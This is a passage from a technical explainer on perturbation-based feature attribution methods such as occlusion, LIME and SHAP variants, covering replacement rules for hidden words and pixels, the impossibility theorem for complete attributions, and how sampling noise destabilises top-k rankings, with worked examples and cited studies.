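| Order | Credit for "not" | Credit for "bad" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "not" before "bad" (three orders) | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| "bad" before "not" (three orders) | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The scores add up to 0.30, the rating of the full phrase (0.8) minus that of the empty one (0.5). They always add up to this difference, because every order starts at the empty phrase and ends at the full one. In "superb and moving", whichever word of praise is added first raises the rating by 0.4 and the other leaves it unchanged, so each gets an average score of 0.2, where occlusion gave zero.

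Listing every order soon becomes impractical, but many orders give a unit the same credit. What matters is the set *S* of units already present when unit *i* arrives. Writing *v*(*S*) for the model's output when only the units in *S* are visible, the score is

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in *S* come before *i*.

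Lundberg and Lee defend this rule by showing that it is the only one with three properties. The scores must add up to the output, a unit absent from the original input must score zero, and if a model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before in every context, the unit's score must not fall. LIME's usual settings violate at least one of these. The rule is unique only once the analyst has decided what hiding a unit means, and none of the properties requires a score to predict the effect of deleting a word, so "bad" can score 0.05 even though deleting it lowers the output by 0.5.

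The other drawback is the cost, because an exact calculation has to run the model on all 2<sup>*M*</sup> masks.

### Shapley values by regression

Kernel SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, estimates Shapley values with a regression like LIME's. The difference is the kernel, which gives a mask that keeps *m* of the *M* units the weight

π(*z*) = (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *m*) × *m* × (*M* − *m*)],

where C(*M*, *m*) is the number of masks that keep *m* units. For the empty input and the full one, the weight is infinite, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both. Software can approximate this with a very large weight, and *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for R and Python, gives a million as an example.

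For a three-word phrase, the formula gives each of the other six masks a weight of 1/3. The best fit that passes through 0.5 for the empty phrase and 0.8 for the full one is

rating ≈ 0.5 + 0.25 × not + 0.05 × bad,

which has the Shapley values as its coefficients. It is a poor description of the fragments. It predicts 0.75 for "not" alone, which the classifier rates 0.3, and 0.55 for "bad" alone, which the classifier rates 0.1. Comparing the surrogate's and the model's ratings of the full phrase, which exposed the bad LIME fit, is no help here because the two always agree.

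The equally weighted LIME fit also gave 0.25 and 0.05, but the two methods agree only because the interaction involves two words. If a classifier outputs 1 only when three particular words are all present, each word's Shapley value is 1/3, while an equally weighted fit to all the masks gives each word 1/4.

On longer inputs, the Shapley kernel differs greatly from LIME's. With 15 units, a mask that hides one unit has about 1,700 times the weight of a mask that hides seven. A mask that hides all but one unit has the same high weight, whereas LIME's kernel would give it almost none. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that this choice of kernel significantly changes how credit for non-linear effects is divided. It also reports that regression estimated the Shapley values of decision trees much more accurately than averaging over a sample of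 orders.

Kernel SHAP can rarely run every mask, so it concentrates on those with large weights. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, give an example with 15 features and a limit of 1,200 masks. Kernel SHAP runs all 30 masks that keep or hide exactly one feature and all 210 that keep or hide exactly two, then draws the other 960 at random. These random draws can change the explanation. The researchers explained one row of a dataset about dry beans 20 times, using 200 masks each time. The selected features varied between runs, with an overlap of 0.74 on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

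Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, traced the error to this kind of random variation. In 250 runs on one prediction from a census dataset, Kernel SHAP had almost no systematic bias. They reduced the variation by pairing every sampled mask with its opposite, which keeps exactly the units the first one hides.

### Grouping tokens with Partition SHAP

Partition SHAP needs fewer model runs because it arranges the units in a tree. It first divides the credit between the two largest branches, treating each as a single unit, then divides each branch's share between its two parts, and continues down to single tokens. The scores are Owen values, a relative of Shapley values for units that belong to groups. According to the documentation of SHAP's Python package, the time for an exact calculation grows with the square of the number of units if the tree is balanced. For 64 tokens, the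 square is 4,096, while there are about 18 quintillion possible masks.

If the tree joins "not" and "bad", the pair receives 0.30 and "overall" receives 0. The next step splits the 0.30 into 0.25 and 0.05. *Partition explainer*, a notebook in SHAP's documentation, explains that credit can stay with a group when the budget runs out early. Here "not bad" would receive 0.30 as a unit, which arguably describes this classifier better than any pair of word scores.

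The tree can also distort the result. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when a review contains at least two of the words "slow", "dull" and "long", and 0 otherwise. The classifier treats the three words the same, so in a review that contains all three, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the tree joins "slow" and "dull", they get 1/2 each and "long" gets 0. Partition SHAP never adds "long" between the other two, so "long" is never the second word added, which is the one that changes the output from 0 to 1.

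### Three sets of scores for one phrase

| Method | not | bad | overall | Runs for *M* units | What the score measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | *M* + 1 | How far the rating falls if only this word goes |
| RISE's formula | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.425 | As many as the user samples | The average rating of fragments that contain this word |
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 2<sup>*M*</sup> if exact | The word's share of the difference between the full phrase and the empty one |

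All three methods rank "not" first and "bad" second, so they would highlight the same top one or two words. But occlusion gives "not" 1.4 times the score of "bad", while Shapley values give it five times the score. Occlusion suits an editor who wants to know what would happen if she cut a word. Shapley values suit someone who needs to divide the whole 0.3 among the words, and RISE is meant for finding the parts of a picture that keep the output high.

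### What a score is relative to

Each of these scores for "bad" depends on which masks the method uses and how it weights them, as well as on the word and the classifier. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) shows this for a version of LIME that adds normally distributed noise to numerical features. With many samples, a feature's score becomes the covariance between the feature and the output, divided by the variance of the noise. The same calculation works for "not bad overall" with equally weighted masks. The covariance between the presence of "not" and the rating is 0.0625, and the variance of its presence is 0.25, so the score is again 0.25. Different masks would give a different covariance for the same classifier.

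Shapley values also depend on the reference, which is the output when every unit is hidden. The reference is 0.5 in the running example. If the classifier instead rated both an empty phrase and "overall" alone 0.7, the score of "not" would drop to 0.15 and that of "bad" to −0.05. The score of "bad" would go from positive to negative even though the rating of every fragment containing "bad" stayed the same. The reference depends on how the analyst hides words. A sentiment example in the documentation of shapiq, another Python package, replaces them with MASK tokens, so its reference is the model's score for a row of MASK tokens.

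Even when all these choices are known, the scores may not answer a user's question. A second classifier could rate the full phrase 0.8 and the empty one 0.5, like the first, but rate "not" alone 0.9 and "bad" alone 0.7. "Overall" again has no effect. The Shapley values are still 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad", so a user couldn't tell from them which classifier was being explained. Yet deleting "bad" raises the second classifier's rating to 0.9, whereas it lowered the first's to 0.3.

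In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the output minus the average output over a reference distribution. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, a linear method scores each feature using only that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a reference and the input, have both properties. Occlusion and RISE are not complete, and LIME generally isn't either, so the theorem does not apply to them.

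The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how a model behaves near one input, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan. The user sees only the scores and must decide which of two possible behaviours the model has. Under the theorem's assumptions, no decision rule can guarantee better results than random guessing across all the models in the class. A rule has a guaranteed rate of correct answers for each behaviour, and the two rates cannot add up to more than 1, which a coin flip achieves.

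To see why, suppose a model whose only feature is income rates an applicant who earns $30,000 at 0.5, and the reference applicant, who earns $20,000, at 0.2. Completeness fixes the score for income at the difference, 0.3. Because the score depends only on these two ratings, it would be 0.3 whether the rating rises or falls with income around $30,000. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any score, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both.

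The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that some of the reference distribution lies outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do. Bilodeau and colleagues say the argument extends to discrete features with more than a few values. A word that is either kept or hidden has only two values, so the theorem does not directly cover word deletion, but the two classifiers above show that the same kind of ambiguity arises there.

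SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, but satisfying them does not help answer questions about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey misstate the theorem when they cite it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and the problem might be less severe for the models people actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether someone could use the scores to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and a version of LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. The image experiments scored single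 pixels, and their version of LIME used random noise instead of hiding superpixels, so they are weak evidence about the superpixel highlights that most LIME users see.

In practice, people may misread a score near zero as "no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that drew this conclusion about eligibility criteria from Shapley values near zero. They recommend defining the question first and then testing it directly on the model. For example, they calculate that if a ten-pixel watermark changes a model's output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs would detect this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and it treats a 5% change in the pixel values as the perturbation.

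## What is put in place of hidden words and pixels

Other importance scores, like Shapley values, depend on how the analyst hides words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, with any method, a word matters to a prediction only in comparison with an input that lacks it. The replacement rule determines what that other input is, so it helps define what the score measures.

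The hypothetical classifier from earlier rated "The acting is superb but the plot drags" 0.86, and deletion gave "superb" a score of 0.55. Suppose it rates the sentence 0.45 when "adequate" replaces "superb" and 0.04 when "dreadful" does. The score of "superb" is then 0.41 with the first replacement and 0.82 with the second. All three scores are correct, but they measure how much the word adds compared with different alternatives, namely no word, faint praise and its opposite.

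### Rules for text

Five rules are common for text. The table shows what each does when "superb" is the hidden word.

| Rule | What the model works on |
| --- | --- |
| Deletion | "The acting is but the plot drags", seven words |
| MASK token | Eight places, with a MASK token in the fourth |
| Zero embedding | Eight places, with only zeros in the fourth word's list of numbers |
| Attention mask | Eight places, but the other words cannot draw on the fourth |
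| Sampling from a language model | Several full sentences with likely words in the fourth place, whose outputs the analyst averages |

Deletion works on any model that accepts text, but it moves every later word one place forward and may break the grammar. Sometimes it leaves a grammatical sentence that makes a different claim. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" produces a sentence that praises the film, so the change in the rating reflects the new claim as well as the missing word. The other four rules keep the remaining words in their original positions. Zero embeddings and attention masks require access to the model's internals, and sampling requires a second model and many more runs.

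Sampling can also give a much lower score than deletion. Suppose a language model fills the gap left by "superb" with "good" with probability 0.5, "great" with 0.3 and "poor" with 0.2, and the classifier rates the resulting sentences 0.80, 0.85 and 0.15. The average rating is 0.685, so "superb" scores 0.175, compared with 0.55 under deletion. The score is low because the word "but" makes praise likely in the gap, so most of the sampled replacements are also positive.

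### Rules for images

For images, the simplest rules fill the hidden region with grey, a blurred copy of the original or random noise. A more elaborate rule uses a generative model to fill it with realistic content. To test how well these rules remove an object, Agarwal and Nguyen took 1,000 photographs of birds, outlined each bird with a segmentation model, filled in the outline and classified the results with Inception-v3.

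| Inside the outline | Photographs classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| The original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated content | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

A random guess among the network's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. Some of the remaining correct answers may come from the surroundings, since open water makes some birds more likely than others, but the surroundings were the same under every rule. Blur leaves much of the bird's colour and shape in place. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 images completely, the average confidence in the correct class was still 0.32. A low score under blur may therefore mean only that the network could still recognise what the analyst meant to hide.

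Noise removed the birds most thoroughly, but it left a bird-shaped patch that no ordinary photograph contains. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off among existing rules for replacing hidden pixels, where rules that removed more information produced stranger pictures. The researchers measured removal by how far the network's class scores fell, and strangeness by the picture's distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features.

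They also gave the network pictures that contained nothing except the fill. For most rules, it still confidently predicted a class, so a grey rectangle that looks empty to a person may still affect the network's prediction. Picard and colleagues therefore computed a fill for each network separately, by searching for an image that brings the input to the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. These images differed greatly between networks. This fill gave a better trade-off than the standard ones, though the comparison favours it somewhat, because they optimised it for something close to their measure of removal. It also requires access to the network's internals, which most users of perturbation methods lack.

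### Lost information or a strange input

Most replacement rules produce off-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. The usual objection is that the model's confidence may fall because the input is strange rather than because information was removed. Hase and colleagues trace the most concrete version of this objection to Hooker and colleagues.

A photograph of a freight car in Agarwal and Nguyen illustrates the problem. The network gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered this to 0.391. Greying out superpixels in the background, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. The grey patches themselves probably disrupted the classification, because if the falls measured only lost information, the background would be much better evidence for a freight car than the car itself. When a generative model filled the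 same regions with plausible scenery, the probability fell less.

Grey regions can themselves push the network towards particular classes. Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 samples that LIME had made by greying out parts of 200 photographs. The network's top label for about 20.5% of them was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom), whatever the photograph showed. When the same regions were filled with generated content instead, the top labels were spread almost evenly.

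In medicine, such errors could be more serious. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. The network's predictions still shifted towards "healthy" when the researchers left the central patches uncovered, where tumours were most likely to be, so hidden tumours were probably not the only cause. Such a systematic shift is called missingness bias.

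Sridhar and colleagues measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies match. If a model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

This measure detects a bias towards one class, but it misses errors that cancel out. If half the scans were healthy and half diseased, a model that misclassified every scan after masking would score zero.

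Hase and colleagues find the usual objection too weak, because for one fixed model it is certain that replacing part of the input caused the output to change. A network trained on images with grey holes might have answered differently, but it would have been a different network. On this view, the figure of 0.003 for the freight car is a correct report of what the network does when someone greys out the background.

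This reply is right about what caused the change, but it doesn't justify the way people usually interpret a highlight. Someone who sees the background highlighted will conclude that the network uses scenery as evidence for freight cars, and the experiment does not support that.

### What readers expect an explanation to report

Hase and colleagues base their own objection on this gap. They suggest that people expect a feature score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a feature as evidence. The training data and training algorithm should therefore influence the score, but the network's random initialisation and the model's prior (the tendencies its design gives it before it sees any data) should not. Training data constrains the model's output on ordinary inputs, but the model has had nothing to learn from on off-distribution inputs, so initialisation and the prior have much more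 influence there. The explanation then conveys a different kind of information than people expect, which Jacovi and Goldberg call social misalignment.

One example is a BERT language model adapted to classify single words as positive or negative by training on a sentiment dictionary. The analyst explains its predictions by replacing words with MASK tokens. Since every input is one word long, masking it always leaves a single MASK token, so every score depends on the model's output for that token. The dictionary does not contain the MASK token, so the model cannot have learned this output from it.

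In a hypothetical example, two copies of the model, trained from different random starting points, give every word in the dictionary the same rating, but copy A rates the MASK token 0.50 and copy B rates it 0.85.

| Word | Rating in both copies | Score in copy A | Score in copy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| decent | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| dreadful | 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.80 |

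In copy B's scores, "decent" counts against a positive verdict, even though the two copies treat all real words identically and differ only on an input no user would enter.

The example is deliberately extreme, since hiding one word in a long review leaves plenty of familiar text. BERT's original training also consisted largely of guessing words hidden by MASK tokens, so its response to one is not pure chance. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that random initialisation affects outputs on ordinary inputs too, so the difference is one of degree. The model's accidental quirks are useful to an engineer testing how it handles damaged inputs once deployed, but not to someone who wants to know what it learned from the reviews.

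A model can also behave differently on perturbed inputs than on ordinary ones, which makes a perturbation-based explanation inaccurate about how the model treats ordinary inputs.

### Five rules compared

If strange inputs are the problem, a rule that disturbs the model less should be better. Hase and colleagues compared the five text rules on two datasets, using ten BERT models and ten models of its close relative RoBERTa for each. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, using the same distribution of masks for every rule, and measured accuracy. They reasoned that if two rules hide equal amounts of text, the one with lower accuracy has produced stranger inputs.

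The attention mask and the MASK token did best. The table shows the largest lead of the better of these two over the third-best rule, in percentage points of accuracy. All four leads were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001).

| | SNLI | SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 1.61 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa | 5.48 | 4.72 |

Zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points behind the MASK token for BERT on SST-2. Deletion, which LIME uses by default for text, was up to 4.72 points behind the attention mask for RoBERTa on SST-2. Sampling from a language model was regularly more than 10 points behind the best rule, which is surprising because it is the only rule designed to produce natural sentences.

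Part of that last gap probably comes from the number of masks used. For the other four rules, the researchers drew ten random masks per input and took the majority prediction, but they used only one mask for sampling because it was so slow. With 80% of the tokens hidden, a given token has an 89% chance of being visible in at least one of ten masks, compared with 20% for a single mask. A majority vote does not combine all that information, but it should still raise accuracy.

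Accuracy is also a less suitable measure for sampling than for the other rules. If the language model replaces "superb" with "poor", the sentence may look normal and the classifier may label it correctly, yet the experiment counts the new answer as an error. So the results are good evidence against zero embeddings but weaker evidence that sampled sentences are strange. For ordinary models, Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or the MASK token.

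### Generated infill

Agarwal and Nguyen had more success with generated content on images. They filled the hidden regions using DeepFill-v1, a network trained to fill gaps in photographs, and left occlusion and LIME otherwise unchanged. A grey 53 × 53 patch placed entirely outside the object changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, while a generated one changed it by 0.04. With generated content, LIME's heat-maps also varied less between runs with different random samples. The improvement was clearest for scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, but ordinary LIME was often steadier on birds and medium-sized objects.

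They also drew boxes around the highest-scoring regions and checked whether these matched boxes that people had drawn around the object. Generated content reduced LIME's error rate from 28.05% to 26.55%, and the sliding patch's from 41.9% to 38.95%. A box around the whole picture has an error rate of about 39%, so even the improved patch was hardly better. The test assumes that the network relies on the object, so a faithful heat-map should fail if the network relies on the scenery instead.

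Generative models can fill hidden regions with the wrong content. DeepFill learned to continue a background across a gap, but when Agarwal and Nguyen kept only a bird and had DeepFill fill in everything else, feathers and beaks appeared in the background. LIME hides about half of a picture at once and will sometimes hide most of the background, so its samples can contain this kind of error. Filling 1,000 samples also takes more than three minutes, at 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor.

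Picard and colleagues make a more basic criticism. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the analyst hides the snow, a generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the winter scene. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the snow gets a low score even though the classifier relied on it. Hiding the dog can mislead further, since the generated snow adds to the evidence for a husky. Realistic content therefore works best when the classifier relies on the object, but the explanation is meant to find out whether it does.

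The same thing happens in text whenever one word predicts another. For example, a classifier might output 1 if a text contains "Kong" and 0 otherwise. If "Kong" is hidden in "Hong Kong", a language model filling the gap will almost certainly put it back. The output then stays at 1, so the only word the classifier uses gets an importance score of zero.

Sarpong and Commey set out the general choice with three definitions of *v*(*S*), the output when only the units in *S* are visible:

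- **Fixed reference:** keep the units in *S* and give all the others set values, such as grey.
- **Marginal:** keep the units in *S*, fill the others with values from randomly chosen inputs, and average *f* over many such draws.
- **Conditional:** average *f* over inputs that contain the units in *S*, which is E[*f*(*X*) | *X*<sub>*S*</sub> = *x*<sub>*S*</sub>].

A good generative model approximates the conditional version. The conditional and marginal versions generally agree only when the units are independent of one another, and words in a sentence and patches in a photograph are not. Suppose a classifier uses "Kong" but not "Hong" when it reads "Hong Kong". The marginal version gives "Kong" nearly all the credit and "Hong" none, but it has to run the classifier on phrases such as "Hong teaspoon". The conditional version keeps the phrases natural, but its Shapley values divide the credit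 equally between the two words. The marginal version is therefore better for learning what the classifier computes, while the conditional version shows which words carry information about the output, whether the classifier uses them or they only help predict other words that it uses.

### Training the model on masked inputs

Developers can train the model on perturbed inputs instead of making those inputs more natural. In what they call counterfactual training, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every input to each training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens visible, chosen at random.

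During training, a masked review keeps its original label, even when the only visible words are "the plot". The model is trained on many such fragments, some from positive reviews and some from negative ones. If 60% of the reviews that leave "the plot" visible are positive, the model minimises its error by outputting 0.6. With enough data, its output on a masked text approaches the probability of the label given the remaining words, which is a sensible meaning for "this word is missing".

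For BERT on SNLI, this training improved accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between the four rules tested, which did not include sampling because it takes too much computation. The largest difference Hase and colleagues report was 2.23 points, between the attention mask and zero embeddings with 80% of tokens hidden. Deletion then worked well enough that they recommend it alongside the attention mask and the MASK token.

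Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The loss was largest, about 1.5 points, on questions about the results of clinical trials, and there was none on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Hase and colleagues consider the loss acceptable, even though the retrained models often do worse on tests of faithfulness. They do not claim that the training removes all influence of the random starting point.

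The main limitation of retraining is that the explanation then describes the retrained model, which is a problem if the developer keeps using the original. Also, an outsider who can only send queries to a company's classifier cannot retrain it.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation and leaves the model unchanged. They replace the model's logits *z*, the raw class scores, with *Wz* + *b*. They choose *W* and *b* so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the complete input as often as possible. For a model with two classes, *W* and *b* contain only six numbers in total. They tested the correction on eight medical datasets. Two of these were sets of exam questions for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, in which they replaced the hidden words with the string "UNKWORDS". The correction often reduced missingness bias more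 than retraining did, though retraining was better on the brain scans. Changing the replacement rule gave inconsistent results.

The correction adjusts only the final class scores, so it can counteract a general lean towards "healthy" but cannot account for whether a particular mask covers the tumour. It may also have little effect on the explanation. If LIME fits the logits and uses one correction for all masks, adding *b* changes only the surrogate's intercept, not the units' scores. If LIME fits probabilities, as it usually does, the shift can change the scores. The corrected classifier is also a new model, so the explanation describes the deployed system only if that system includes the correction.

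### Should only familiar perturbations count?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an explanation is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input within a stated tolerance, and the model's training covered those changes. The paper calls the second condition validity. Zero embeddings and random tokens fail it on most models, because the models' output on them is extrapolation.

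The researchers' company, Guide Labs, built its own language model, Steerling-8B, to meet these conditions. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, with MASK tokens, and the model learns to restore the originals. The training data therefore includes texts with one hidden token as well as texts with almost everything hidden. To score an input token, the method replaces it with a MASK token and measures how far the logit of the chosen output token falls.

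Validity addresses the single-word sentiment example, since a model trained this way has learned what to output when a word is missing. But it doesn't address interactions, such as the one that gave "superb" and "moving" occlusion scores of zero. Those scores correctly predict the effect of masking either word alone but not of masking both, even if the model was trained on masks like these. This is why Madsen and colleagues need their first condition. Whether an explanation meets it depends on which masks the stated set includes.

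The definition also rules out most current explanations, because few developers train their classifiers on masked inputs and outsiders often cannot find out whether they did. Someone examining such a model without retraining it can still report the replacement rule, as Sarpong and Commey ask, and repeat the analysis with a second one. If a superpixel ranks high with a grey fill but not with blur or generated scenery, its score depends at least partly on the fill.

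## How sampling noise and settings change the ranking

Two LIME runs on the same sentence can highlight different words even when the replacement rule is fixed, because each run draws a different sample of masks and gets slightly different scores. A sentence of 40 distinct words has 2<sup>40</sup> masks, and the Python package's default of 5,000 samples covers about one in 220 million of them.

The scores vary with the choice of masks when the model has interactions between words. If each word's effect were the same in every mask, a regression on all the words would give the same scores for almost any sample. In "not bad overall", however, "bad" raises the hypothetical classifier's rating by 0.5 when "not" is visible and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is hidden. Suppose LIME draws 100 masks by coin flips and weights them equally. If 50 of them keep "not", "bad" scores about 0.05. If 55 keep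 it, "bad" scores about 0.095, and if 45 do, about 0.005. Counts five away from 50 are common, so "overall", which has no effect, outscores "bad" in about 22% of runs. With 5,000 masks, this almost never happens.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the fit weights samples by their proximity to the original. The weights keep heavily perturbed samples from dominating the fit, but they also reduce the effective sample size. For a long text at the default kernel width, 5,000 weighted samples are equivalent to about 3,300 equally weighted ones, by a standard approximation.

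Later measurements contradict the 2016 remark, at least for some models. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on one prediction, with 1,000 samples and five selected features per run. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. For a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 hospital readings, two runs on the same patient agreed on the top feature only 37% of the time.

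Both datasets are tables of numbers, for which LIME draws new values instead of hiding words, so the figures do not apply directly to text. The sepsis network is also a hard case, and Zhou and colleagues doubt that a linear surrogate with a few features suits it at all.

### Why the cut at k magnifies noise

Suppose two units have true scores of 0.12 and 0.11, and sampling gives each measured score an independent standard error of 0.02. The difference between the measured scores is 0.01 on average, with a standard error of √(0.02<sup>2</sup> + 0.02<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 0.028. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the weaker unit ranks higher in about 36% of runs. Four times as many samples halve the standard errors, but the weaker unit still ranks higher in about 24% of runs. Reducing this to 5% takes about 22 times the original number of samples.

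If both units are well inside the top *k*, the swap does not change which units a reader sees. If the cutoff falls between them, the explanation highlights only one, and two independent runs highlight different ones about 46% of the time, even though the scores differ by only 0.01.

The choice of k can determine whether the highlighted features change between runs. In another 20 runs on the breast-tumour classifier, the same two features always took the first two places, so a top-two highlight would never have changed. But one of them came first in 15 runs and the other in 5, so a top-one highlight would have changed often.

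The number of samples needed to rank two features reliably grows with the inverse square of the gap between their scores. Separating scores of 0.120 and 0.119 takes 100 times as many samples as separating 0.12 and 0.11 with the same reliability. A long review may have dozens of words with small, similar scores, and which of them make the top k depends heavily on chance. K-LASSO can make this worse, because the Lasso tends to admit some irrelevant features early.

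### Sampling until the order settles

S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, lets the data determine the number of samples. It works as follows.

1. Draw an initial set of perturbed inputs, 1,000 in their experiments, and start along the Lasso path.
2. At each step, find the two candidate features that correlate most strongly with the part of the output that the surrogate does not yet fit.
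3. Test whether the gap between the two correlations is large enough that a second run would probably rank them in the same order.
4. If it is, admit the stronger feature and continue. If not, estimate how many samples would settle the order, draw that many and restart the path.
5. Stop when the surrogate has *K* features. If the estimate exceeds a preset maximum, use the maximum and follow the path one last time without tests.

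The maximum is necessary because two features may have exactly equal effects, and then no number of samples would settle their order.

With *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> for the two correlations, the test in step 3 requires

*c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>2</sub> > *Z* √(2*s*<sup>2</sup>/*n*),

where *n* is the number of samples, *s*<sup>2</sup>/*n* is the estimated variance of the gap, and *Z* is 1.645 for an error rate of 5%. The 2 is there because the test compares two runs, and both have sampling errors.

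If the correlations were 0.12 and 0.11 with standard errors of 0.02, the right-hand side without *Z* would be 0.04. The gap of 0.01 is only 0.25 times that, so S-LIME would require (1.645/0.25)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 43 times as many samples.

To compare the methods, Zhou and colleagues ran each one 20 times and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of runs. The index is the number of features that the two runs' lists share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of the lists. Two lists of five that share two features score 2/8 = 0.25.

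| Average Jaccard index | LIME, top 1 | LIME, top 5 | S-LIME, top 1 | S-LIME, top 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast tumour | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, first patient | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sepsis, second patient | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.78 |

S-LIME is much more stable, but it could draw up to 10,000 samples for the tumour and 100,000 for each patient, while LIME had 1,000. Ordinary LIME would also have been more stable with more samples, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from the test and how much from the extra samples. The test adds an estimate of how many samples are enough. The remaining variation for the tumour was in fifth place, where two features had nearly equal effects.

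### Fixing the masks in Kernel SHAP

Kelodjou and colleagues trace Kernel SHAP's instability to how it spreads its random draws. They group masks into layers, where layer *i* contains every mask that keeps or hides exactly *i* units. In their example with 15 units and 1,200 masks, Kernel SHAP spreads 960 random draws over the more than 32,000 masks in layers 3 to 7.

ST-SHAP, a variant of Kernel SHAP, fills the layers in order. With the same budget, it runs all 910 masks in layer 3 and chooses only the last 50 at random, from layer 4. A budget of 30, 240 or 1,150 masks exactly fills the first one, two or three layers, so no masks are chosen at random. At such budgets, ST-SHAP selected the same features in every run, and its surrogates fitted the model about as well as Kernel SHAP's.

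The version that takes the least compute uses only layer 1, which has 2*M* masks for *M* units. Each unit's score is then the average of the effect of adding it to the empty input and the effect of removing it from the full input. The method adds the same constant to every score so that the scores sum to the output on the full input minus the output on the empty input.

Kelodjou and colleagues report that layer 1 ranks features in almost the same order as exact SHAP values. Average agreement, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), ranged from 1.0 down to 0.64, depending on the dataset and model. "Almost" overstates the agreement in the worst cases, since a τ of 0.64 means that about 18% of feature pairs are in the opposite order.

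Layer 1 fails badly on the earlier classifier that looks for at least two of the words "slow", "dull" and "long". For a 20-word review that contains all three, the output is 0 when only one word is kept and 1 when only one word is removed. Every word therefore scores 0.05, including the 17 that the classifier ignores, although the three relevant words have Shapley values of 1/3 each. These scores cannot rank the words, and repeating the calculation does not change them.

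Fixing LIME's random seed produces identical highlights every time, but it doesn't bring the scores any closer to the values they would approach with more samples.

### Are the selected units clearly apart from the rest?

Instead of changing the sampling, an analyst can repeat an explanation and check how much the scores of different units overlap. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a method 50 times on one input and estimate a distribution for each feature's score. The distance between two features is

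*d* = 1 − (area under both curves) / (area under at least one curve),

so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

If both distributions are normal with the same spread σ and their means differ by Δ, the distance becomes

*d* = (2Φ(*z*) − 1)/Φ(*z*), with *z* = Δ/(2σ),

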